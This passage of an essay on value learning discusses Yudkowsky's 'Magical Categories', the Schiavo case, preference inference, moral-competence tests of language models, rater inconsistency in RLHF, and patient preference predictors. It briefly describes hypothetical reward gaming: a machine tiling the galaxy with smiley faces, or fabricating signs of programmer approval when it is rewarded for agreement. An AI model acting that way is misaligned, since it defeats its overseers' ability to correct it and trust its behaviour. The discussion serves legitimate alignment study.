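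Ventilators and feeding tubes produced patients who were neither clearly dead nor clearly alive, exposing what Waismann called open texture in the word "dead". A brain scan can't settle whether such a patient is still a person unless people already agree on which facts matter, and they have to work that out by moral argument. In Yudkowsky's view, people redraw the boundary as they argue, which both clarifies and changes what they value. If so, judgments they made before the argument cannot contain its result.

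Yudkowsky's later post, *Magical Categories*, applies this to machine learning. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that engineers train simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines learned as the basic motivation of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not be fooled by a picture that any human can tell from a real face. But a machine that can tell the two apart must still decide whether both count as smiles, and nobody labelled a microscopic smiley face during training. Hibbard finds the answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings might just as confidently count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

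The same post contains the best-known version of the Schiavo argument. Suppose a machine learns from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations Schiavo's case raises did not affect who was labeled alive or dead. Yudkowsky concludes that these considerations "cast no shadow on the training data" and that generalizing from the labels cannot recover them.

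### Counting the concepts that fit

A small example shows how much the old labels leave undecided. Suppose a learner knows whether each past patient breathes and whether her cortex works. The records contain only patients with both functions, whom their doctors labelled alive, and patients with neither, whom their doctors labelled dead.

Two yes-or-no features allow four kinds of patient. A concept of "alive" has to classify each kind as alive or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. The past records settle the answers for two kinds and leave the other two open, so 2² = 4 concepts fit all the records.

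| What "alive" means | Breathes, cortex does not work | Cortex works, does not breathe |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Alive | Dead |
| Having a working cortex | Dead | Alive |
| Both | Dead | Dead |
| Either | Alive | Alive |

Schiavo belongs in the middle column, where she is alive under two concepts and dead under the other two. The last column describes a fully conscious polio patient who depends on a ventilator. Practically everyone would call him alive, and adding him to the records rules out the concepts "breathing" and "both". Schiavo is still alive under one of the two remaining concepts and dead under the other. A learner can therefore get informative new examples without getting any closer to deciding the case it faces.

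If we add a third feature, whether the patient can swallow, and every past patient had either all three features or none, there are eight kinds of patient and 256 possible concepts. The records still cover only two kinds, which leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the records. A patient like Schiavo, who breathes but has no working cortex and cannot swallow, is alive under 32 of these concepts and dead under the other 32. The split is just as even for any other kind of patient missing from the records, because for every concept under which that kind is alive, there is another that differs only in that the kind is dead.

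With k features and m kinds of patient in the records, 2^(2^k − m) concepts fit the records. For ten features and two kinds, that is 2¹⁰²² concepts. A learner therefore needs a reason beyond the data to prefer one concept, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. The most common bias, towards simple concepts, doesn't help in the two-feature example, because "breathing" and "having a working cortex" are equally simple but classify Schiavo differently.

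### Several answers, or no answer yet

The example proves only that the old data fit several answers. This is true of all learning from examples, including learning about plain facts. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. They took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network learned to recognize the weather. New photographs exposed the error, because whether a photograph contains a tank doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

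Similarly, waiting can test a learner's predictions about which unresponsive patients will wake up, but not its judgment about whether a patient who never wakes is still a person. There are no more possible concepts for values than for tanks, but with values, people's own judgment is the only check on a wrong guess.

Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that the considerations that would decide the new case were not yet influencing the people who supplied the labels. This could be true in two ways. A doctor in 1900 who had signed hundreds of death certificates may have cared about awareness all along, and would have said at once that Schiavo was gone if someone had described her to him. His certificates would still look exactly like those of a colleague who cared about breathing. Or he may have had no view, and would have had to reason his way to one.

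The certificates don't help in either case. But if the doctor already had a view, a better question would have revealed it, and so might his letters, his religion or how he treated patients in a coma. The answer is missing from everything he had said and done only if he had no view. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the answer is missing from the labels, not that the doctor had no answer. Yudkowsky's earlier post supports this reading, since it points out that someone could have asked such questions at any time, without waiting for technology to raise them. John Locke did so in 1694, when he argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and Vitoria had discussed the duty to eat more than a century before that. A learner that had read both would have known some of the relevant considerations, though not which of them the doctor would find decisive.

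The evidence from patients suggests that some people have an answer in advance and others do not. Members of the Dutch associations who kept the same wishes through illness and bereavement probably had one, while at least some of the patients whose choices a preselected box could change probably did not.

Language models trained only on old texts might allow a more direct test. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used one called Talkie, trained on pre-1930 English texts, including books, newspapers and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cutoff dates from 1875 to 1930. A researcher could describe a patient like Schiavo to models trained in different ways on texts from the same period. If the models mostly agreed, the old texts would seem to favor one answer. If they split as the 64 concepts do, that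 would support Yudkowsky's argument.

Even a clear result would be evidence about texts more than about people. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. They used Talkie to study people living today, 240 of whom tried to predict the moral verdicts of either Talkie or a modern model. Talkie is also much smaller than current models and less coherent in long conversations, so a strange answer about a feeding tube might only reflect that weakness. Asking a modern model to play a doctor from 1900 is not a good substitute, because *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompting produces convincing results.

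### Inferring values from choices

A learner could also watch what people do instead of collecting their labels. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip. The probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) = e^(β × U(a)) / Σ e^(β × U(b)),

where U(a) is how much she values a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best option.

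Suppose a hospital consultant advises on ten similar patients and recommends keeping the feeding tube for six and withdrawing it for four. If β is 1 and she values keeping the tube 0.41 more than withdrawing it, the formula gives a 60 percent chance that she recommends keeping it for each patient. On this account, her values were fixed and the four recommendations to withdraw it were mistakes.

But her values could have changed after the fifth patient. If the difference was 1.39 for the first five patients, she would recommend keeping the tube 80 percent of the time, and if it then fell to −0.41, she would do so 40 percent of the time. The expected total is again six out of ten, so a learner given only the totals can't tell whether her values changed.

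The order of her recommendations is weak evidence of whether her values changed. Suppose she recommended keeping the tube for four of the first five patients and two of the last five. Even if her values were fixed and the six recommendations to keep the tube fell in random order, at least four would come in the first half about 26 percent of the time. Hundreds of choices would show whether her values had changed, but few people make that many about feeding tubes.

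The formula also does not determine how strong her preference is, because multiplying β by any positive number and dividing the utilities by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same 60 percent could come from a careful consultant with a slight preference or a careless one with a strong preference.

All of this assumes that errors are random, but many errors in surveys and clinical studies leaned in a particular direction. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about a person's errors. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all her biases and turns those scores into behavior. The learner observes only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and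 R.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the most favorable case for the learner, in which it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits the person's behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behavior regardless. So whatever a machine does to serve that person, it cannot rule out a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

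Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, meaning the one that the shortest computer program could describe, doesn't settle what she values. Several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, she wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, she wants only to do whatever she does at each moment. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which both the values and the planner are reversed. If a mother has sat at her daughter's bedside for years, her behavior fits the explanation that she loves her daughter and acts on it, but it also fits the explanation that she hates her and fails every day to do what she wants.

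Nobody would take such an absurd explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need them too. They call these normative assumptions and show that they cannot be derived from observation or from a preference for simpler explanations. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, but their arguments for this are mostly informal.

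This problem is separate from Yudkowsky's, in which the learner has never seen the borderline cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner knows what the person would do in all of them and still can't tell which of her choices are mistakes. The two problems probably make each other worse. People agree fairly well about what counts as a mistake in ordinary life, but they could not agree on whether Michael Schiavo, when he stopped seeking treatment for his wife, had learned something or was motivated by money. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The standards people use to identify mistakes can therefore change in the same way as their verdicts.

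### Learning how people reason

One objection is that a learner could learn how people reach verdicts, as well as the verdicts themselves, and apply the same reasoning to a new case. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which language models predicted whether people would find it acceptable to break a rule. The models' predictions were better when they worked through each case step by step. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a program groups situations by how people judged them and a language model then looks for descriptive features that the situations in each group share. The system can then apply those features to a situation it hasn't seen.

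This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system can learn nothing beyond the labels, but it is less clearly a reply to Yudkowsky, who concludes in *Magical Categories* that a solution has to go beyond generalizing from labelled examples. A system that finds the features behind past judgments may still miss a consideration that first becomes relevant in the new case, much as Ruth's pool of sentences lacked the principle she needed.

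Models also tend to raise somewhat different considerations from people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the points that people and models thought an answer to a dilemma should cover. From 500 dilemmas, the researchers selected the 100 where people seemed to have raised the most points that the models had missed. The points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while those that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. This comparison leaves out the points that both raised and uses dilemmas selected for what models seemed to miss, so it doesn't show that models usually overlook harm.

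Even a perfect model of someone's reasoning might not give a single answer if her conclusion depends on the order in which she hears the arguments.

### Agreement on most new cases

Another objection is that unfamiliar cases are usually easy. An ancient Greek would never have heard of a car, but he would need no moral argument to see that running over a child with one is wrong. A learner that gets such cases right may do well enough, even if nobody can settle the harder ones.

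Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, provide some evidence on how much people agree about unfamiliar cases. They took 30 short descriptions of behavior from earlier studies and changed a few words to alter the meaning. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In their published table, the ratings vary more for the reworded version on 28 of the 30 items, and the average standard deviation rises from about 1.6 to 2.2.

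People agreed less about the new versions, but not necessarily because they disagreed about morality. Some of the new sentences are bizarre, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and others are easy to misread. On average, people approved of helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, probably because many misread "into" as "across".

How much a few disputed cases matter depends on how the learner uses its concept. Suppose it misjudges 10 options out of every 1,000. If it advises doctors on cases as they come in, it will be wrong about 1 percent of the time, which may be better than the doctors manage. But if it searches all 1,000 options for the one that scores highest, it will choose wrongly if even one misjudged option scores above every good one. Hibbard's imagined machine has this problem, since it would look for whatever produces the most smiles by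 its own standard. The objection is therefore persuasive for an adviser with a limited job, but much less so for a system that searches widely for the best possible outcome.

### Asking people

A learner that can't decide a case could ask about it. In the three-feature example, the 64 concepts split evenly over Schiavo, so the learner could detect that it needs to ask, and one answer would rule out half of the concepts. Six well-chosen questions would settle the whole concept.

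Real cases have far more than three features. With 20, there are over a million kinds of patient, so the learner has to generalize from a few answers, which again requires an inductive bias. It must also notice when a case is doubtful, which it can't do if it has already settled on one concept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models tend to express exaggerated, almost all-or-nothing preferences in moral dilemmas where people's answers are more mixed. Such a system could be least likely to ask in the cases where people disagree. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues add that existing tests do too little to check whether models recognize when they need more information.

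Yudkowsky had already considered the proposal to ask people. His earlier post ends by observing that a machine could also draw the boundaries of "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" in the wrong place. In 2004 Hibbard suggested that people's expressions of agreement should correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then manufacture things that resemble programmers saying yes. This worry is serious for a powerful system that is rewarded for agreement, but not for a program that only sends doubtful cases to a hospital ethics committee.

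The learner must also decide whom to ask. Schiavo's husband, her parents, her bishops and the disability groups would have given different answers, and she could not give one herself. If the person asked has no settled view, whoever worded the questions and supplied the facts also influences the value that person forms. That may be acceptable if the questions are fair and the person has time to think, but the learner is then helping to form the value as well as finding out what it is.

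### Language models that have read the arguments

The machine in Yudkowsky's example learned only from labelled pictures, whereas today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including years of argument about Terri Schiavo. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that these models should change how hard people think it is to specify human values.

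Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, caring about them, and giving people a usable way to find out how good any outcome is. He accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues never thought understanding would be the hard part, and he doesn't claim that OpenAI's GPT-4 cared about human values. But he argues that they did think it would be hard to give people a usable way to judge outcomes, and that GPT-4 came close to doing this about as well as an ordinary person would. People can describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it is good.

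*Magical Categories* gives Barnett's reading some support. In it, Yudkowsky writes that the real problem is "one of communication", and that no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category such as "good". In his reply to Barnett, however, Yudkowsky says he never thought a superintelligent machine would have trouble predicting what people will approve of. He thinks the difficulty is making the machine's own preferences match the prediction. The two statements are compatible, because a machine with extensive knowledge of people can predict their approval in ways that a classifier trained only on labels cannot.

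Another participant compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. Both instructions are short, but nobody thinks the phone call would solve the problem. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the decision-making system and have access to all its information. This answers the practical side of the comparison, but it doesn't help if neither the stranger nor the model has a good answer because nobody has yet thought the case through.

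The disagreement is partly about which values the model is supposed to learn. Barnett's standard is the judgment of ordinary people, so stated values are close to what he needs. The later parts of Yudkowsky's post concern what people would conclude after "full-fledged moral arguments", which is closer to reflective values. A model could do very well by the first standard, and whether it met the second would still be an open question.

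On the Schiavo case, a modern model is in a much better position than the ancient-Greece learner. Its training text includes the considerations on both sides, and it can report how many people accepted each. But people never agreed, so the text doesn't contain a single boundary for it to learn. The argument also applies to the next unfamiliar case. Suppose surgeons could replace a patient's lost cortex with an implant that restored her speech and awareness but none of her memories. A model could use Locke, McMahan and the Schiavo case to reason about whether the patient had returned, but it could not look up how people had settled the question.

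Recent studies have found that models can do noticeably worse on cases that only resemble familiar ones. Schröder and colleagues gave their 30 descriptions to four models. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded versions. People's average ratings moved by 2.2 points between the two versions, while those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, moved by only 0.4. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners. GPT-4o-mini approved of the second campaign almost as strongly as the first.

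These results fit the idea that the models were responding more to familiar wording than to what happened. But the four models were old or fairly small even in 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The sentences also differ from real borderline cases, because people could usually see what had changed. A model that misses the change has misunderstood the facts, but it might understand the facts of the Schiavo case and still fail on it.

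Kilov and colleagues tested whether language models could find what matters in a longer story. Their research group, the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, reports in *Language Model Moral Competence* that the models beat people without training in ethics on the standard stories researchers use. On new stories that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than those people. Standard stories usually make clear what is at stake, but in a real new case, noticing that a detail matters may be the hardest step.

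Dilemmas that are new to a model are hard to find. To build a test set, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) took dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them. The researchers kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2 percent) that the model never identified as coming from the forum. Even these may resemble thousands of others in the training data, so good results on them would be weak evidence of how a model would handle a case like Schiavo's in 1990.

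### Predicting a verdict and acting on it

A model that predicts people's verdicts perfectly may still not use them to decide what to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described someone who witnesses wrongdoing by a person they may be close to, and asked models separately what would be morally right, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would decide. A model could answer that reporting a brother is right, that most people would not do it, and that it would report him itself. That last answer is still only a statement, much as a man who tells a pollster what he would do about his wife's feeding tube has not yet made the decision.

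Some researchers therefore want to test models' reasons as well as their verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations give too much weight to the accuracy of verdicts and too little to the quality of the reasoning. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026) describes the "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. A fluent argument about a familiar case could be copied from the training data, so cases that differ from familiar ones in a morally important way make better tests.

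Good reasons would make it more plausible that a model could handle a new case, but they would not guarantee that it acted on them. Some participants in the discussion of Barnett's post doubted that prediction and preference are as distinct as Yudkowsky suggests. They asked how anyone could know that a model which reliably follows moral instructions is only predicting and doesn't want to follow them. Others replied that what matters is whether the behavior would survive greater capability and attempts to manipulate the model. Researchers can test that without settling what the model wants, by giving it a task where doing something it has called wrong would bring it closer to its goal.

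## Tests of models trained on people's moral choices

The most direct way to test whether someone's old judgments predict her new ones is to train a model on her choices and see how often it predicts the next ones. Keswani and colleagues did this with choices between kidney patients, using a design like Boerstler's but with many more people.

### Sixty pairs of patients, several times over

Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Each again had 60 choices between two fictional patients, who now differed in eight ways: number of dependent children, years of life gained, time spent waiting, hours they could work after the transplant, chance of rejecting the kidney, level of obesity, past drinking, and number of violent crimes committed.

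Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other. In the two hardest, the facts split four to four. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin would do so 34 to 38 percent of the time, rather than 50, because with only six to ten answers one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. On the pair with the least consistent answers, participants departed from their usual answer about half as often as a coin tosser would.

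Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To see whether people had changed how they decided in general, Keswani and colleagues compared the models fitted to each participant's separate sessions. They had two sessions' models predict the same 10,000 random pairs and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 percent of the pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

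Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Slips at a fixed rate would not cause this, so it is weak evidence that people's ways of deciding had changed. A mood that lasted a few days could have had the same effect.

### Fewer factors, or shifting ones

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on each measure and looked at how the fitted models changed from session to session.

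| Participants | Repeated answers | Session models | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steadier | Steadier | Relied more and more on their most important fact |
| 49 | Steadier | Less steady | The same, but starting from a more complex model |
| 55 | Less steady | Steadier | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| 153 | Less steady | Less steady | Used many facts, with large shifts in their weights |

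The people in the top two rows may have tired of comparing eight facts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a learner should give the later choices less weight if people were tired, but more weight if they had worked out what mattered to them.

A model fitted to wavering answers will shift between sessions even if the person's values stay fixed, so the 153 people in the bottom row may not be reweighting their values, although they look like the best candidates. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in this group's weights. That correlation doesn't help distinguish reweighting from wavering, because the total adds up the changes between sessions and so can never fall. These participants also answered faster than the 55 people in the row above, which suggests that some of them were not thinking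 very hard.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the wavering was more than random noise, because it was more common on pairs that a participant's own model rated as close, among people who used many facts, and among people who took longer to answer. The longer times are evidence against simple carelessness. But the standard formula for inferring values from choices also predicts more errors when two options are nearly equal in value, so the link with close pairs would appear even if nobody's values had changed.

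Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. Oddly, these ratings matched the choices least well among the people with the most stable answers. They said that many facts mattered, but their choices depended on only a few. The difference between groups was borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them. A fact that someone uses only to break ties could matter to her and still have little visible effect on 60 choices.

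The paper concludes that choices alone can't show why any one participant changed, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. That would help, but stated reasons can be unreliable too. In the trick questionnaire experiment, people argued fluently for answers they had never given.

### What the models got wrong

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict the choices. Two were small neural networks trained on one participant's choices at a time. The third was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on half of everybody's choices pooled together. With one of the individual networks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady participants than for the 147 steadiest. GPT-2 had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more mistakes than the individual networks in every group. The paper's summary gives the gaps as "5-16%",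 which a reader could mistake for a relative increase.

Some of the gap was unavoidable, because no model can predict a random slip. If a woman departs from her usual answer on 20 percent of hard pairs, even a perfect model of her values would mispredict those answers. A high error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misrepresents her values or she is undecided.

The rise in error over time is more informative. In one of the paper's regressions, a network trained on the first session starts with an error rate of about 14 percent for the steadiest group and 24 percent for the least steady. The rate rises about twice as fast for the least steady group. Error for that group also rose clearly when the network was trained on the third or fourth session, but not when it was trained on the second.

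We would expect this if people's values were changing, but also if people were getting more careless. Training a model on the last session and using it to predict the earlier ones could separate the two explanations. The first session should be the hardest to predict if values had changed, since it is the furthest away in time, and the easiest if people had only become more careless.

These changes occurred within about two weeks, among members of the public choosing between hypothetical patients. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods and note that medical professionals might decide differently.

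### When the learner picks the questions

Making sixty choices in a session is demanding, so some researchers use active learning, in which the model chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. If those answers make it fairly clear that someone favors patients with more years to gain, the model stops testing that preference and presents a pair in which years to gain and time on the waiting list nearly balance, because the answer to a close question rules out more possibilities than the answer to an obvious one.

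Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, pointed out that active learning usually relies on the assumption that preferences stay the same during the questioning. They used simulated people to test what happens when preferences change. Each simulated person scored patients by giving every fact about them a weight, and changed the weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some kept only the most important fact, some kept a single fact at random, some went from one fact to many, and some switched to entirely new weights.

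When each patient was described by five facts, the better of two active methods recovered well and soon outperformed a learner that asked random questions. With ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Outdated answers harm an active learner because they stay in its data and have also determined which questions it asks.

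The simulations also modeled two kinds of inconsistency that both appear as a person contradicting herself but affect learning differently. In the first, she weighs the facts the same way every time but sometimes slips when answering, mostly on close pairs. The better active method still beat random questions, even when slips were frequent. In the second, her weights vary around an average each time she answers. Active learning then helped only if the variation was small.

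In the 2025 study, the change in participants who came to rely on their most important fact resembled the mildest of the simulated changes, although it happened gradually rather than all at once. The 153 least steady participants, more than a third of the sample, look more like the cases that active learning handles badly. A cautious designer could have the learner repeat a few old questions at random to detect when the earlier answers no longer hold.

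Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues specified that they meant unstable judgments about what to do, and they cited earlier work arguing that the underlying values are generally stable. The simulations and the kidney choices can't test that claim, because both contain only judgments.

### Ratings of a chatbot's answers

Companies that train language models collect judgments on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's ratings of the language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly. If a rater has no opinion but clicks a number anyway, that click still slightly influences how the language model behaves.

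Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings are not settled preferences, and they sort these into three kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference is formed on the spot. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads an answer. Raters may also disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind. Repeating the question won't reveal this, since each may answer consistently.

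The paper combines measurements with judgments and arguments, and its conclusions are broader than its measurements. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, 240 of 673 comparisons differed by that much. But in many of those comparisons, one request really was worse. The researchers later counted about 106 in which the rater had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which is not really inconsistent. A cleaner result comes from three pairs that made the same request in different words, where 16.7 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

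The finding that dropping inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts also calls for caution. The analysis counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores varied a lot among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much they varied overall. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a discerning rater could also count as inconsistent. An appendix reports that the majority flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters counted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6 percent may combine these two counts, in which case dropping the inconsistent raters reversed fewer verdicts than that figure suggests.

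The researchers used their judgment to classify 44 cases in which someone had given very different scores to the same exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real preference that had not yet settled. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political content, which is a tiny sample for moral values, and the researchers classed none of those as a non-attitude.

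Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these problems distort the finished language models. Decades of survey research support this argument, but the paper doesn't test it. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

They propose three levels of checks. The cheapest is to show raters 5 to 8 percent of their items again, with at least 20 others in between, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. A more thorough check also involves rewording 10 to 15 percent of the items without changing their meaning. The most expensive involves repeating 20 to 30 percent of the items after a week or two, comparing raters from different cultures, and interviewing some raters about how they understood the instructions. Developers could then exclude or discount unreliable answers, or rewrite the questions that caused them.

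These checks are a sensible way to find noise, but on their own they would also penalize a rater who gave two different answers to one question because she had changed her mind. Asking her why, or asking the question a third time some weeks later, would help distinguish her from someone who was guessing.

### Relatives and patient preference predictors

Doctors already depend on a kind of value learning when a patient can't speak. In much of the United States, they ask a surrogate, who is a relative or another chosen person, to say what the patient would have decided. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates guessed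 right about 68 percent of the time, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007).

Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and physicians did worse than either. The review also found no benefit from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand, though results from individual studies are mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review in which median accuracy was 71 percent, includes one study that linked earlier discussions to better guesses and another in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about her values.

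A percentage like 68 means little unless we know how much the patients' answers varied. In a study of stroke treatment that shares the 2006 review's main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates guessed 96 percent of the patients' answers correctly. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for 97.5 percent. Corrected for chance with the same kind of formula as model stability, the surrogates' agreement with patients was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are "no more reliable than chance" may refer to results like this. That is too strong as a general claim, because 68 percent would be well above chance on questions that divide patients evenly.

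If surrogates often do no better than a guess based on what most people want, perhaps doctors could use that guess directly. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule drawn from opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4 percent. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because the scenarios that the rule could handle were easier. The rule used no information about individual patients, so on average the surrogates' personal knowledge gave them no advantage over it.

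However, average accuracy does not show whose wishes are predicted wrongly. In one cited survey, 75 percent of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about all of those people and wrong about everyone else, including anyone who shares George's view of human life. Surrogates who were right 70 percent of the time about both groups would be less accurate on average than the rule, but they would predict the minority's wishes far better.

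Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, their "patient preference predictor" would use large surveys of people's backgrounds, attitudes, experiences and wishes in many medical situations. It would estimate what a particular patient would want, based on the answers of similar people. Critics objected that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy, because the prediction rests on other people's reasons. The idea has also attracted commercial interest. Keswani and colleagues disclose that one of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

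In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues answered the objection about autonomy by proposing a personalized version, the P4, which would be a language model trained further on material from the patient herself. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the proposal, mentions social media posts as one source of this material. In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proposers still describe what it would do "if realized". Its accuracy can't be compared with the surrogates' 68 percent until someone builds and tests one.

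A P4 would also face the difficulty the courts had with Terri Schiavo's remarks. Most people write little about feeding tubes, and what they do write may be a reaction to a film or a friend's illness. The model could fill the gap by generalizing from what similar people have said, but the more it does so, the more it resembles the population predictor it was supposed to improve on.

Some surrogates would not want a prediction to make the decision, even if it were accurate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that the surrogate should have the final say. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

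### Accurate about which wish?

All these accuracy figures compare a guess with what a patient said about an imagined situation, usually at around the same time. But the wish that matters is the one she would have when the decision arises, and Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to know it. If patients' answers waver and their wishes sometimes change, the published figures could be too high or too low.

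Surrogates seem less accurate than they are when patients' answers waver. If patients give their settled answer 86 percent of the time, roughly the stability people showed on hard kidney pairs, a surrogate who always picked the settled answer would score only 86 percent. A group of surrogates who scored 68 percent would have picked the settled answer about 75 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.68).

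Lasting change has the opposite effect. Suppose a predictor is right about 78 percent of patients' wishes today, but 20 percent of the patients reverse their wishes before they lose the ability to decide. If the reversals are unrelated to whether the prediction was right, the predictor will match only about 67 percent of the later wishes (0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.67). A study that collects both answers on the same afternoon cannot detect this loss. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same problem and notes that human surrogates have it too.

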